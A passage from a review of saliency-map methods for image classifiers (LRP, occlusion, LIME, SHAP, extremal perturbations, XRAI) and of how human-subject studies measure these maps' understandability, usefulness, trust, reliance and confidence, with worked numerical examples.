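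The rule produces very large shares when contributions nearly cancel. With a relevance of 1 and contributions of 3 and −2.9, the shares are 30 and −29. A variant called the epsilon rule moves the denominator away from zero. If epsilon is 1, the shares shrink to about 2.7 and −2.6, but they add up to about 0.1, so most of the relevance is lost. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* used this setting for the last layer of networks that classified tissue images, and a different rule for the convolutional layers. Its maps show evidence for a class in red and against it in blue.

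Bach and colleagues acknowledge that their conditions allow many solutions, and the choice of rule can change the resulting map considerably. In *Challenges in explaining deep learning models for data with biological variation*, Tětková, Dreier and colleagues (2024) applied three sets of LRP rules to the same network and barley grain and got visibly different maps.

One popular rule ignores negative contributions. In the example with a relevance of 8, it would give the three neurons 4.8, 3.2 and 0. Applying this rule through a deep network multiplies the relevances again and again by matrices without negative entries. *When Explanations Lie* (2019) shows that a long chain of such multiplications approaches a matrix of rank 1, which can produce only one pattern, made brighter or darker. The map for "cat" then looks like the map for "dog", whatever the last layer contributed. The paper found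 this convergence in VGG-16 and ResNet-50 for every method of this family that it tested except DeepLIFT, which compares each neuron's activation with its activation on a reference image.

*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) traces the behavior of guided backpropagation and several LRP-type methods to a shared step that filters out negative signals. Its theory explains why these methods produce clear maps, do well in tests that cover parts of the image, and change little when the network's weights are randomized. A map may therefore do well in those tests without being specific to the class.

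### Occlusion

Covering a region of an image is the most direct way to find out whether it matters. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square across photographs and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, covering the dog's face sharply lowered the probability of "Pomeranian" and changed the network's label to "tennis ball".

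Occlusion can also correct a wrong guess based on a late layer. In a photograph of a car, the strongest feature map responded to the text on the car, but covering the wheel reduced the probability most.

The size of the square and the distance between positions limit the map's detail. Moving a 32-pixel square in steps of 8 pixels across a 224-by-224-pixel photograph requires running the network 625 times. A smaller square gives finer detail but may cover too little of the image to change the score.

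Occlusion can miss evidence that appears twice. For example, a network might give a photograph a score of 10 for "dog" if it detects at least one of two ears, and 0 otherwise. Covering either ear alone leaves the score at 10, so the occlusion map is blank at both ears even though the score depends only on them.

### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, hide several regions at a time. Their method, LIME, first divides the photograph into superpixels, which are connected patches of similar pixels. It makes many copies of the photograph, greys out a random selection of superpixels in each and records the probability of the class. Finally, it fits a weighted sum to the results:

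$$\min_w \sum_{z'} \pi(z')\left(f(z') - w^T z'\right)^2$$

The list $z'$ has a 1 for each visible superpixel and a 0 for each hidden one, and $f(z')$ is the network's output for that copy. The factor $\pi(z')$ is larger for copies closer to the original. The weight $w_i$ becomes the value of superpixel $i$ in the map. To keep the map simple, LIME keeps only a fixed number of superpixels, which was 10 in Ribeiro and colleagues' example with the Inception network.

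The shape of the superpixels limits what the map can show, because every pixel in a superpixel receives the same value. LIME's default segmentation algorithm is Quick-Shift. *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME* (2019) tried other algorithms on malaria images and found that LIME marked different regions. Tětková and colleagues likewise got different maps of one grain by changing only the segmentation.

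The result also depends on the fill colour, which *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) describes as a setting that the user fixes in advance. On a scanned page, a white fill erases the text but leaves the margin unchanged, whereas a black fill turns the margin into a large dark block. A grey fill creates photographs unlike any in the network's training data, so the score may change because the copy looks strange rather than because evidence is missing. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019) therefore fills the gaps with plausible content from an image generator. This avoids grey patches, but the result then depends on what the generator produces.

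LIME's default settings in that paper were 50 superpixels and 1,000 samples. Fifty superpixels allow about $10^{15}$ combinations, so LIME samples only a tiny fraction of them and can give a different map on a second run. Ribeiro and colleagues thought the weighting made the method fairly robust to this randomness. Explaining one Inception prediction took them about 10 minutes.

A map of image regions cannot explain some model behaviour. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". The tone covers the whole picture, so no selection of superpixels can explain the label.

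### SHAP on image regions

SHAP, by Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, also hides regions but divides the score by a formula from game theory. For a photograph with $M$ regions, the value of region $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\left[f(S\cup\{i\}) - f(S)\right]$$

$F$ is the set of all regions, and $f(S)$ is the network's output when only the regions in $S$ are visible. The formula gives the average change in the output when region $i$ is revealed, taken over every possible order of revealing the regions one at a time.

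In the example with the two ears, the first ear to appear raises the score from 0 to 10 and the second adds nothing. Each ear comes first in half of the orders, so SHAP assigns 5 to each and marks both, while occlusion marks neither.

Lundberg and Lee prove that, among methods that add up one value per region, only these values satisfy three conditions. The values must add up to the output, a region that is absent from the start must get 0, and a region's value must not fall if the network changes so that the region contributes more. LIME can violate the first condition. If it fits a constant and two weights to the four possible images of the ears, counting each image equally, the constant is 2.5 and each ear gets 5. The fit then predicts 12.5 for the intact photograph, whose true score is 10.

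An exact calculation needs the output for all $2^M$ combinations. Lundberg and Lee's approximation, Kernel SHAP, fits a weighted sum as LIME does but weights the samples differently:

$$\pi(z') = \frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{|z'|}\,|z'|\,(M-|z'|)}$$

$|z'|$ is the number of visible regions. With 10 regions, a copy with one or nine visible gets a weight of 0.1, while a copy with five visible gets about 0.0014. LIME gives the most weight to copies close to the original, but Kernel SHAP weights those copies the same as copies with almost everything hidden, which are the least like real photographs.

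The three conditions do not specify how to hide a region. In theory, SHAP averages the output over all plausible contents of the hidden part. In practice, it must approximate this average, commonly by assuming that regions are independent, although neighbouring regions of a dog clearly are not. The segmentation, the fill and the number of samples therefore affect a SHAP map as they do a LIME map.

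### Extremal perturbations

Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, search for the region of a given size that keeps the class score as high as possible when everything else is blurred:

$$m_a = \arg\max_{m:\;\text{area}(m)=a} S_c(m \otimes x)$$

Here $m$ is the mask that marks the visible region, $a$ is the region's share of the photograph and $m \otimes x$ is the partly blurred photograph. An earlier method by Fong and Vedaldi combined the score, the mask's size and its smoothness in one formula. The result depended on how the user weighted these terms, and there was no clear way to compare the choices, a problem that fixing the mask's size removes.

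The researchers repeat the search for several sizes, from 5% to 80% of the photograph, and pick the smallest mask that reaches the score of the intact photograph. For a photograph of a porcupine, showing about 15% of it gave a higher score than showing all of it. Blurring the most important 20% lowered the score about as much as blurring everything.

An unrestricted search for a mask can find patterns that exploit weaknesses of the network and mean nothing to a person. Fong and colleagues therefore allow only smooth masks, which also gives the maps their rounded shapes. Each mask takes 1,600 optimisation steps. The user chooses the blur, the smoothness and the minimum score.

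Either ear alone is enough for the network to classify the image, so the smallest sufficient mask contains only one. The other ear therefore looks irrelevant in the map.

### XRAI

*XRAI* (Kapishnikov, Bolukbasi and colleagues, 2019) combines Integrated Gradients with image regions. It computes Integrated Gradients once with a black baseline and once with a white one, so that both black and white objects can receive attribution. It then segments the photograph at six scales, which makes the result less dependent on any single segmentation, and widens each segment by 5 pixels to include its edges. Starting from an empty mask, it repeatedly adds the segment that brings the largest gain in attribution per unit of area, and the map ranks the segments by the order in which they were added.

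Adding up the pixel values within a region can cancel out misleading ones. In Kapishnikov and colleagues' photograph of a cat and a dog, the cat's pixels had both positive and negative values for the class "cat", but their sum was positive. The sum for the dog's pixels was negative because the dog lowered the probability of "cat".

XRAI's regions follow the edges of objects more closely than Grad-CAM's blobs. When a photograph contained two birds, XRAI could select both, whereas Grad-CAM tended to mark the area between them. The difference is sometimes small. *Development and validation of a deep learning model*, on signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays, shows both kinds of map for ten X-rays. The two maps mostly mark similar regions but occasionally differ in the regions' size and intensity.

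A map that highlights a whole region can hide detail within it, and the region may not be the object the prediction is about. *Predicting and Explaining Mobile UI Tappability with Vision Modeling and Saliency Analysis* (2022) used XRAI to explain why a network predicted that people would tap a particular element on a phone screen. A map could highlight text next to a button because the text made the button look tappable, not because people would tap the text.

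If software scales each map's colours to that map's own maximum, weak evidence in one photograph gets the same dark shade as strong evidence in another. Tětková and colleagues recommend one fixed scale for all the maps in a set. This helps only if the values are comparable between images, and XRAI's values are not comparable, according to the paper on phone screens.

### The methods side by side

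The table includes the five pixel-gradient methods for comparison. A "run" is one pass of an image through the network.

| Method | Question it answers | Resolution | Changes with the class? | Typical look | Cost | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | How fast does the score change with each pixel? | Pixel | Partly | Scattered dots | One backward pass | Zero where the score has levelled off |
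| Gradient times input | How much does each pixel add, if the network were a weighted sum? | Pixel | Partly | Dots and edges | One backward pass | Black pixels always get zero |
| Integrated Gradients | How does each pixel account for the change from a baseline? | Pixel | Yes, mainly in the signs | Fine grain and edges | 20 to 300 backward passes | Depends on the baseline |
| SmoothGrad | What is the average gradient around this image? | Pixel | Partly | Softer patches | About 50 backward passes | Depends on the amount of noise |
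| Guided backpropagation | Which pixels have a purely positive path to the score? | Pixel | Barely | Crisp outlines | One backward pass | Similar map for random weights |
| Grad-CAM | Which late-layer regions support the class? | Often 14 by 14 cells | Yes | One smooth blob | One run, partial backward pass | Can mark unused regions |
| Grad-CAM++ | The same, with equal attention to small parts | As Grad-CAM | Yes | Larger or multiple blobs | About the same as Grad-CAM | Leaves out evidence against the class |
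| LRP | How does the output divide among the pixels? | Pixel | Depends on the rule | Fine red and blue detail | One run, one backward pass | Positive-only rule ignores the class |
| Occlusion | How far does the output fall if one patch disappears? | Patch | Yes | Coarse squares | Often hundreds of runs | Misses duplicated evidence |
| LIME | Which weighted sum of regions best imitates the network nearby? | Superpixel | Yes | A few whole patches | About 1,000 runs | Varies with segments and samples |
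| SHAP | What is each region's average contribution over all orders? | Region | Yes | Whole patches, for and against | Up to $2^M$ runs | Relies on unrealistic images |
| Extremal perturbation | What is the smallest region that keeps the score high? | Smooth mask | Yes | Compact rounded area | 1,600 steps per mask | Omits equally good evidence |
| XRAI | Which regions have the most attribution for their area? | Merged segments | Yes | Areas that follow objects | Two Integrated Gradients maps plus segmentation | Hides detail within regions |

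### Different maps for different questions

Two saliency maps of the same photograph can differ and both be correct, because they can be made to answer different questions. Elisha and colleagues classify these questions by reference frame and level of detail. The reference frame is whether a map explains a class alone or in comparison with another class. The level of detail ranges from a single class, such as "husky", to a group of classes, such as "dog".

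For example, a hypothetical network computes each class score by adding one number for an animal's head and one for its coat.

| Region | Husky score | Shih-tzu score | Cat score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Coat | 3 | 0 | 3 |

A map for "Why husky?" gives the head a score of 5 and the coat a score of 3. For "Why husky and not shih-tzu?", subtracting the shih-tzu's scores leaves 0 for the head and 3 for the coat. For "Why husky and not cat?", the head gets 4 and the coat gets 0. A map for "Why dog?" that averages the two breeds' scores gives the head 5 and the coat 1.5. All four maps are faithful to the network, even though the coat accounts for all of the difference between husky and shih-tzu and none of the difference between husky and cat.

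Most saliency methods and most automated tests of faithfulness consider only one class at a time. To test a map for "husky and not shih-tzu", Elisha and colleagues propose removing the highlighted pixels in steps of 10% and recording the gap between the two classes' probabilities. If the map is faithful, the gap should shrink as pixels are removed.

Some methods implicitly compare classes. LIME usually explains a probability, whereas Grad-CAM explains the class score. If covering a region lowers only the score for "whippet", a map based on probabilities shows the region as evidence against "greyhound", but a map based on scores leaves it blank.

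The taxonomy does not explain every disagreement. For the network with the two ears, occlusion gives the ears 0 and 0, SHAP gives them 5 and 5, and an extremal perturbation selects only one, even though all three concern the same class, "dog". Occlusion measures the effect of removing one ear, SHAP divides the credit between them, and extremal perturbation searches for a sufficient part. A viewer therefore needs to know how importance is defined in the method, as well as the class and the comparison.

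Not every odd map can be explained by the methods answering different questions. An LRP map that is the same for every class cannot explain why the network preferred one of them. Maps computed from altered images can also differ only because someone chose another segment size or fill colour.

### Saliency maps and radiologists' outlines

One of the most thorough comparisons of saliency maps with human outlines uses CheXlocalize, a collection of chest X-rays on which radiologists outlined ten findings, such as fluid around the lungs or an enlarged heart. Its test set has 668 X-rays from 500 patients. Two radiologists drew the reference outlines, and three others independently outlined the same findings to show how closely experts agree.

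The researchers tested seven methods: Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, Integrated Gradients, Eigen-CAM (another method based on late feature maps), DeepLIFT, LRP and occlusion. They turned each saliency map into an outline by keeping only values above a threshold. Intersection over union is the area shared by this outline and the reference outline, divided by the total area they cover. If each covers 100 pixels and they share 50, they cover 150 in total, and the result is 50/150, or 0.33. The hit rate is more lenient, because it only requires the map's highest point to fall inside the reference outline.

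All seven methods did significantly worse than the three radiologists. Grad-CAM was generally the best of them, but across the ten findings its overlap was on average 24.0% lower than the radiologists' and its hit rate 29.4% lower. The shortfall in overlap was largest for lung lesions, at 76.2%, but for consolidation, where fluid or other material fills part of the lung, Grad-CAM's overlap was 128.1% higher than the radiologists'. Experts also disagreed considerably, and the radiologists' highest average overlap with the reference was 0.720, for an enlarged heart.

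Grad-CAM did worse on small, elongated or irregular findings. The researchers suspected its coarse grid was the cause, since a 14 by 14 grid stretched over an X-ray of about 2,000 by 2,000 pixels has cells more than 140 pixels wide. Pixel-level methods produced grainy maps, which the researchers blurred before measuring overlap. For Integrated Gradients with one of the networks, they averaged over squares of 100 by 100 pixels. The scores therefore depend partly on how the researchers processed the maps.

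Grad-CAM's maps could overlap poorly with findings that the network classified well. The network recognised support devices, such as pacemakers and tubes, with a score of 0.969, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Yet Grad-CAM's overlap with the outlines of these devices was only 0.163, and its highest point fell inside them in 35.5% of cases. Overlap tended to be better when the network was more confident, but the correlation across all findings was only 0.285.

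These results, like any comparison with human outlines, measure agreement with people and cannot establish whether a map is faithful to the network. If a network detected collapsed lungs by the tubes that doctors insert to treat them, a faithful map would mark the tubes and score badly. The researchers acknowledged that poor overlap could come from the network, the saliency method or both, and that it was hard to tell which from the comparison. *MedicalPatchNet* uses the same outlines to compare a new network design with Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ and Eigen-CAM maps of a standard network, and its localisation scores have the same limitation.

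Experts' outlines can also be a doubtful standard. Tětková and colleagues asked an annotator to mark the parts of barley grains that showed a fungal infection or a damaged husk. An infected grain may look pinkish all over, and where husk is missing, it is unclear whether to mark the bare area or its border. The researchers kept only images in which the answer seemed obvious to the annotator, which makes the test cleaner but leaves out the difficult cases.

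The position of the object in everyday photographs can inflate a map's score on a pointing test, which checks whether the map's brightest point falls on the object. In Fong and colleagues' test on the PASCAL VOC image collection, extremal perturbations succeeded in 88.0% of cases for VGG-16, Grad-CAM in 86.6% and the plain gradient in 76.3%. Always pointing at the centre of the photograph, without using a network, succeeded in 69.6%.

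Kapishnikov and colleagues found that XRAI clearly beat Grad-CAM on only one of the two kinds of test. When they compared the maps with the outlines of objects in ImageNet photographs, XRAI scored 0.836 and Grad-CAM 0.742 on a scale from 0 to 1. They also started from blurred photographs, sharpened the regions each method had ranked highest and measured how well the network recovered its original prediction. On that test, XRAI scored 0.720 and Grad-CAM 0.703 with the Inception network, but Grad-CAM was slightly ahead with ResNet50, by 0.760 to 0.749.

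## How understandability, usefulness, trust and confidence are measured

User studies require people to use the saliency map, unlike comparisons of the map with a radiologist's outline. Researchers can either ask participants for their opinion or give them a task and record how well they do it.

| Quality | What participants say | What participants do |
|---|---|---|
| Understandability | Rate how clear the map is or how well they understand the network | Predict the network's output |
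| Usefulness | Rate how much the map helped (perceived usefulness) | Perform a task with and without the map |
| Trust | Answer a trust questionnaire | Accept or reject the network's labels (reliance) |
| Confidence | Rate how sure they are of each answer | Give answers that researchers can compare with those ratings |

### Understandability

Robert Hoffman and colleagues developed the Explanation Satisfaction Scale for people who have just used an AI system and its explanations. In the version in *Measures for explainable AI* (2023), participants rate their agreement with seven statements on a five-point scale. The first is "From the explanation, I know how the [software, algorithm, tool] works." Others concern whether the explanation has enough detail, is useful to the person's goals and shows how accurate the system is. *Explaining AI Without Code* (2026) uses a version with an eighth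 statement, that the explanations allow users to judge when they should trust the model. Because the scale covers perceived usefulness and some aspects of trust as well as understanding, its average is a poor measure of understandability alone.

Hoffman and colleagues warn that people can feel satisfied with an explanation even when their understanding is incomplete or wrong. Asking participants to predict the network's labels tests that understanding. *Measures for explainable AI* recommends that participants also rate their confidence and explain each prediction, which helps researchers tell a lucky guess from a correct idea of how the network works.

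Colin and colleagues split their prediction experiments into three sessions. In each, participants studied five images with the network's labels, with or without saliency maps, and then predicted the labels of seven new images. Participants saw no maps during the test, because a map can reveal the label. If a method drew a different symbol for each class, people could identify every label without learning anything about how the network works. Participants could look back at the images they had studied, so the test depended less on memory.

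Prior knowledge can also distort the result. When a network is nearly always right, anyone who recognises the animal in an image can predict the network's label. Colin and colleagues therefore used equal numbers of correctly and incorrectly classified images in their experiments with huskies, wolves and foxes.

One test may not be enough to measure how well someone understands a system. *Measures for explainable AI* cites a study in which people who drew better diagrams of a system did not predict its behaviour any better. In another study, people ran a simulated industrial process well even though their understanding of it was limited or even incorrect.

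### Usefulness

To measure usefulness, researchers compare how well people do the same task with and without maps. Colin and colleagues express the result as a ratio:

$$\text{Utility} = \frac{\text{accuracy after training with maps}}{\text{accuracy after training without maps}}$$

If people predict 75% of the network's labels after training with maps and 60% after training without them, the ratio of the two accuracies is 1.25. The highest possible ratio depends on how hard the task is. If people already predict 90% of the labels without maps, even perfect predictions give a ratio of only 1.11.

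Colin and colleagues call this ratio usefulness, but it applies only to predicting the network's output, not to image-focused tasks such as identifying a leaf.

Accuracy also leaves out the cost in time. Only 10 of the 68 studies in Müller's review measured how long participants took.

### Trust and reliance

Researchers most often measure trust in AI with a questionnaire that Jian, Bisantz and Drury developed in 2000 for automated systems. *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* lists all 12 of its statements. Five express distrust, such as "The system is deceptive" and "I am wary of the system." The other seven mostly express trust, such as "The system is dependable" and "I am confident in the system." Participants rate each statement from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely").

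Many researchers reverse the five distrust answers, so that a 7 becomes a 1, and average all 12 into one trust score. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, tested whether the answers support a single score. They showed 1,485 people videos of chatbots and self-driving cars that worked well or failed. Trust and distrust scores correlated at −0.70, whereas Jian and colleagues had found −0.95 or stronger and concluded that the two were opposite ends of one scale. A statistical model with separate trust and distrust factors fitted the answers better than a model with one factor, although it still missed the usual target on one measure of fit. Scharowski and colleagues recommend reporting two scores, but concede that some of the separation could come from people misreading the negative statements.

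A single score can hide large differences between participants. If one participant answers 6 to all 12 statements, and another answers 3 to every trust statement and averages 1.8 on the distrust statements, both get a combined score of 4.33. The first reports strong trust and strong distrust, perhaps because the system handles some images well and others badly. The second reports little of either, perhaps because they know too little about the system to judge it.

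The questions must also specify whether they are about trust in the network or in the saliency map. A participant may trust the network but doubt the map, so in *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025) asked about each separately.

Reliance is a behaviour, and the simplest way to measure it is to record whether people accept or reject the network's labels. In another design, participants first label an item themselves, then see the network's label and may change their own. *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019) recorded such changes as "observed trust" alongside participants' ratings of trust. Participants can switch to the network's label only on items where they first disagree with it, so a study may need many items to collect enough disagreements.

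*Is Ignorance Bliss?* (2023) asked doctors and students whether they would recommend or reject an image-classifying model after seeing an explanation. The researchers invented the models and drew the saliency maps by hand, which let them control what each map highlighted. The answers record only what participants said they would do, since nobody had to work with the model afterwards.

### A worked example of reliance

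Suppose a network labels 100 images and gets 80 right. One group of people accepts or rejects each label without seeing saliency maps, and a separate group does the same with the maps. A judgement is right if the person accepts a correct label or rejects a wrong one.

| | Without maps | With maps |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels accepted, out of 80 | 64 (80%) | 72 (90%) |
| Wrong labels accepted, out of 20 | 8 (40%) | 12 (60%) |
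| Right judgements, out of 100 | 64 + 12 = 76 | 72 + 8 = 80 |

Accuracy rises by four points, so someone looking only at accuracy would conclude that the maps helped. But overreliance also rises, from 40% of the wrong labels to 60%. People with maps accept more correct and wrong labels, and they are worse at telling the two apart, as the gap between the acceptance rates shrinks from 40 points to 30. Someone who accepted every label would also make 80 right judgements.

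The gain depends on how often the network is right. If $p$ is the share of correct labels and the acceptance rates stay the same, maps change accuracy by

$$0.10p - 0.20(1-p)$$

The number of right judgements rises only if the network is correct more than two thirds of the time. With 50 correct and 50 wrong labels, it would fall from 70 to 65. Two studies could therefore observe the same behaviour and reach opposite conclusions because one used a realistic mix of images and the other used equal numbers of correct and wrong labels.

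One kind of error may also do more harm than the other. In the example with 80 correct labels, maps prevent eight needless rejections but lead people to accept four more wrong labels. If accepting a wrong label does more than twice as much harm as rejecting a correct one, the maps cause more harm than they prevent. Readers can work this out only if a study reports acceptance separately for correct and wrong labels.

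### Confidence

Studies usually measure confidence by asking people after each answer how sure they are. Researchers can use the average rating to see whether saliency maps make people more confident, but they also need to check whether people are more confident when their answers are correct.

Suppose two participants each get six of ten answers right. The first rates their confidence as 5 for every right answer and 2 for every wrong one, for an average of 3.8. The second averages 3.8 on both right and wrong answers. They have the same accuracy and average confidence, but only the first person's ratings help show which answers to check.

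In *ODAM* (2023), which introduced a type of saliency map for networks that locate objects, participants saw a map, drew a box around the object they thought the network had detected, and rated their confidence. The researchers could then compare participants' confidence with whether their boxes were correct.

Confidence can also mean something closer to trust. *Evaluating the Explainability of Attributes and Prototypes for a Medical Classification Model* (2024) asked participants how confident they were that the model's output was correct. When the output was wrong, their confidence tended to rise with the amount of explanation. This is a sign of misplaced trust that the average rating alone would not show.

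*HIVE* (2021) uses a similar question to measure confirmation bias, the tendency to accept whatever seems to support a conclusion. Participants see one prediction with its explanation and rate their confidence in the prediction. In a second task, they see several predictions with explanations and must pick the correct one. This requires them to compare explanations, so finding each one plausible is not enough. According to Müller, the study used generic labels, such as "class 1", so that participants could not rely on their own knowledge to recognise the object and choose its name.

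### Single questions and forced choices

Some studies measure trust or clarity with a single question, sometimes taken from a longer questionnaire. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* describes a four-item scale covering predictability, dependability, faith and trust, from which many researchers kept only the trust item. Researchers can't tell from a single rating of 4 out of 5 whether the person found the system accurate or merely pleasant to use, or whether that person would answer related questions consistently.

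In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), 166 participants compared two kinds of explanation for a system that detects fake reviews. Their ratings of satisfaction and understandability had a correlation of about 0.99, so the two scales provided almost no separate information. The researchers attributed such overlaps to a halo effect, in which a general impression influences every answer.

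Forced preference has a different weakness. Participants must choose between two maps, so one wins even if both are useless. The result also does not show whether the winner is better than no map. Participants could choose guided backpropagation only because its outlines are crisp.

### Control conditions and placebo maps

A condition without saliency maps shows how well people do with the network's output alone. If the comparison group sees neither the output nor the map, any improvement might come from the output rather than the map. Müller had to exclude several studies for this reason.

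Maps could also improve results by making people look longer or take the task more seriously. To check this, researchers use placebo maps, which look like explanations but contain no information about the network. Colin and colleagues used maps of what stands out in a photograph, such as a bright object on a dark background. Compared with no maps, this placebo gave utility ratios of 0.95, 1.02 and 0.94 in their three experiments. Extra engagement therefore does not seem to explain the benefits they found with real maps.

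The same figures show why a placebo cannot replace the no-map condition. In the experiment with foxes, the plain gradient did better than the placebo, but its ratio of 1.00 meant no improvement over showing no map. A placebo can point people to the wrong features, so a real map may do better only because it is less misleading.

Studies with text have found that even random explanations can affect reliance. In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018), participants judged whether texts were deceptive after seeing a machine's prediction and highlighted words. They followed the machine's prediction 78.7% of the time when the highlighting was real and 73.4% when it was random. Because random highlighting also raised acceptance significantly, the content of the real explanation accounted for only part of the effect.

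*Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) used real explanations written for other cases as placebos. Participants judged how large a prediction error was, and their accuracy was 45.0% without a written explanation, 47.9% with the right one and 45.8% with one from another case. These differences were not statistically significant. Average confidence rose from 3.81 without an explanation to 3.95 with the right one and 3.90 with the wrong one, though the second increase narrowly missed significance. A saliency map from another photograph could serve as a similar placebo, but people might see at once that the coloured region missed the object.

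Each study needs its own placebo group, because placebo explanations do not always work as well as real ones. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) surveys earlier experiments, including one in which placebo explanations strongly increased agreement with a classifier and another in which people's confidence differed between meaningful and meaningless explanations.

### Assigning people to conditions

Colin and colleagues used a between-subjects design, in which each person sees only one condition, because people who had already seen the images might do better the second time whether or not the maps helped. They criticise an earlier study of tabular data in which everyone worked through the same cases first without explanations and then with them. The original husky and wolf study used the same order, so some of the drop in trust could have come from seeing the images twice.

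In a within-subject design, each participant works both with and without maps. This removes differences in ability between groups, so the study usually needs fewer people. Researchers can reduce order effects by having half the participants start with maps and by using different images in the two conditions. They should also swap the two image sets between groups, in case one set is easier. But people who have seen the maps may keep looking for the highlighted features after the maps are gone, and changing the order does not prevent that.

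### Comprehension checks, sample size and expertise

Kares and colleagues asked participants three comprehension questions and removed anyone who failed twice, because people who misunderstand the colours on a map cannot test it fairly. Such checks make the data cleaner but exclude people who find saliency maps hard to understand, so a high understandability score applies only to those who passed.

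A study needs enough people and enough images of each kind, both correctly and wrongly labeled. In the worked example, a single participant would see 80 correct labels but only 20 wrong ones. By the usual approximation, the margin of error would be about 9 percentage points for an 80% acceptance rate on the correct labels and about 21 points for a 40% rate on the wrong ones. Overreliance is therefore harder to measure than overall accuracy when the network is usually right.

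Colin and colleagues had about 30 people in each condition, and Kares and colleagues calculated they needed 174 participants for their three groups. With small groups, finding no significant difference between two kinds of map does not show that they are equally good. About half of the studies in Müller's review reported no statistical analysis of performance.

Researchers also decide who counts as an expert. Kares and colleagues recruited graduates in information and communication technology, but about half had no experience with saliency maps. That half would count as experts if researchers classified participants by degree, but not if they classified them by experience with the maps. Two studies could therefore report different results for experts because they recruited different kinds of people.

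### A survey with ten familiar animals

Stefanowski (2026), in *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data*, describes how these choices arose in a survey Zofia Frackowiak designed for a master's thesis. The survey compared three methods. RISE hides random parts of an image and records the effect, ACE searches for recurring visual concepts, and ProtoPNet compares parts of an image with learned prototypes.

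Frackowiak needed images that students and researchers from different fields could all judge, and chose ten well-known animals, including the elephant, panda and zebra, based on a pilot study. Participants could easily recognise these animals and tell whether a particular body part was visible. Such familiar images suit a survey of opinions, but they would be a poor test of whether maps help people name animals, because participants could already do so without help.

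The methods' different graphic styles also confused people in the pilot, so Frackowiak converted all the maps to one format, with a coloured outline and clearer highlighting. Participants could then compare the selected regions without the original colours influencing them, but the survey no longer tested the maps as the methods normally display them.

For each photograph, participants saw up to six maps without the methods' names and chose up to two as the best. They could also choose none, so they did not have to state a preference. Frackowiak collected 148 completed surveys and converted the choices into points. ProtoPNet received 1,045 points, ACE 763 and RISE 643. The ranking varied by animal, with ACE scoring highest for the bison. People who reported experience with explanation methods leaned more towards ProtoPNet, while those without it preferred ACE.

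Answers to a separate questionnaire about which body parts mattered most for recognising each animal help to explain the votes. Points for ACE correlated most strongly with expecting the trunk to matter for elephants, while points for ProtoPNet correlated with expecting stripes to matter for tigers and zebras. People seem to have preferred maps that highlighted the features they would have used themselves, so the ranking reflects agreement with human expectation, not faithfulness.

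Participants generally did not express distrust of the network's predictions, but the survey did not test whether the maps increased their trust. Stefanowski concludes that human evaluation should go beyond simple satisfaction questionnaires, and recommends a pilot study and extra questions to check participants' answers. The survey would have needed a no-map group and a prediction task to test whether the winning maps also helped people understand the network.

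## Whether people can predict the network from its maps

Two studies tested whether seeing some of a network's saliency maps helps people predict its output for new images. The first, from 2020, found a small benefit. In the second, from 2021, the benefit ranged from large to none, depending on what the network used to classify the images.

### Cats and horses

Alqaraawi and colleagues recruited 64 people with a technical background, without controlling for how much they knew about machine learning. The network was VGG-16, retrained to detect 20 kinds of object in photographs from the PASCAL VOC collection. The researchers did not try to maximize its accuracy, because they wanted participants to learn about its weaknesses as well as its strengths.

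Participants predicted whether the network would detect the animal in 14 new photographs, seven for "cat" and seven for "horse". Each correct prediction earned them an extra 50 pence. Each new photograph came with 12 similar ones from the training set and the network's result for each. The network had correctly found the animal in six of these examples, missed it in three, and detected an animal that was not there in the other three. Half of the participants saw LRP maps beside the examples, but nobody saw a map of the new photograph. Half of those with maps and half of those without also saw bar charts of the network's ten highest class scores.

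Participants with maps predicted 60.7% of the results correctly, compared with 55.1% for participants without them. The difference was barely significant (p = 0.045) and amounts to less than one extra correct answer in 14. Given the spread of individual results, the true gain could be anywhere from almost zero to about 11 percentage points. The bar charts made no significant difference. Confidence was about the same in all four groups.

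Even 60.7% was lower than the 71.4% that anyone would have scored by answering "yes" every time. For each animal, the network correctly detected it in three photographs, missed it in two and wrongly detected it in two, so "yes" was the right prediction for ten of the 14 photographs. The examples had a similar share of detections, nine out of 12.

Participants tended to assume that the network would be right. They predicted a correct result in 67.3% of cases, although the network was correct in 42.9%. Across all groups, they predicted 79.4% of the correct detections, but 46.9% of the false detections and 36.7% of the misses.

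Judging by the published averages, nearly all of the benefit seems to have come on images where the network was wrong. For animals that the network missed, participants' accuracy was about 30% without maps and 44% with them, while for correct detections it was about the same in both groups. This fits the Bayesian Teaching study of 2021, in which maps helped people anticipate the network's errors. But Alqaraawi and colleagues warn that their design does not allow firm conclusions about each kind of result, partly because it included no photographs in which the network correctly detected nothing.

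The maps had a much clearer effect on what people believed about the network. Participants also listed two or three features they thought the network was sensitive to. Among those who had seen maps, 83.9% of the features were ones that a map could highlight, such as ears or legs, compared with 54.6% among those who had not. For horses, people with maps more often named the legs, outline, tail and belly, while people without them more often named the background and colour. The researchers had no independent record of what the network used, so these answers show that people took in what the maps highlighted, but not whether they were right about the network.

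A map shows how important a horse's legs were in one photograph. It doesn't show how far the score would fall without them, or whether a visible tail would make up for the loss. Someone who knows that legs matter therefore still can't tell whether the network will detect a horse photographed from the front or standing behind a fence. Alqaraawi and colleagues add that maps may draw attention away from properties of the whole image, such as contrast or lighting, which they cannot mark. Maps of missed animals were almost useless because the network had found little evidence for a horse, which left little to highlight.

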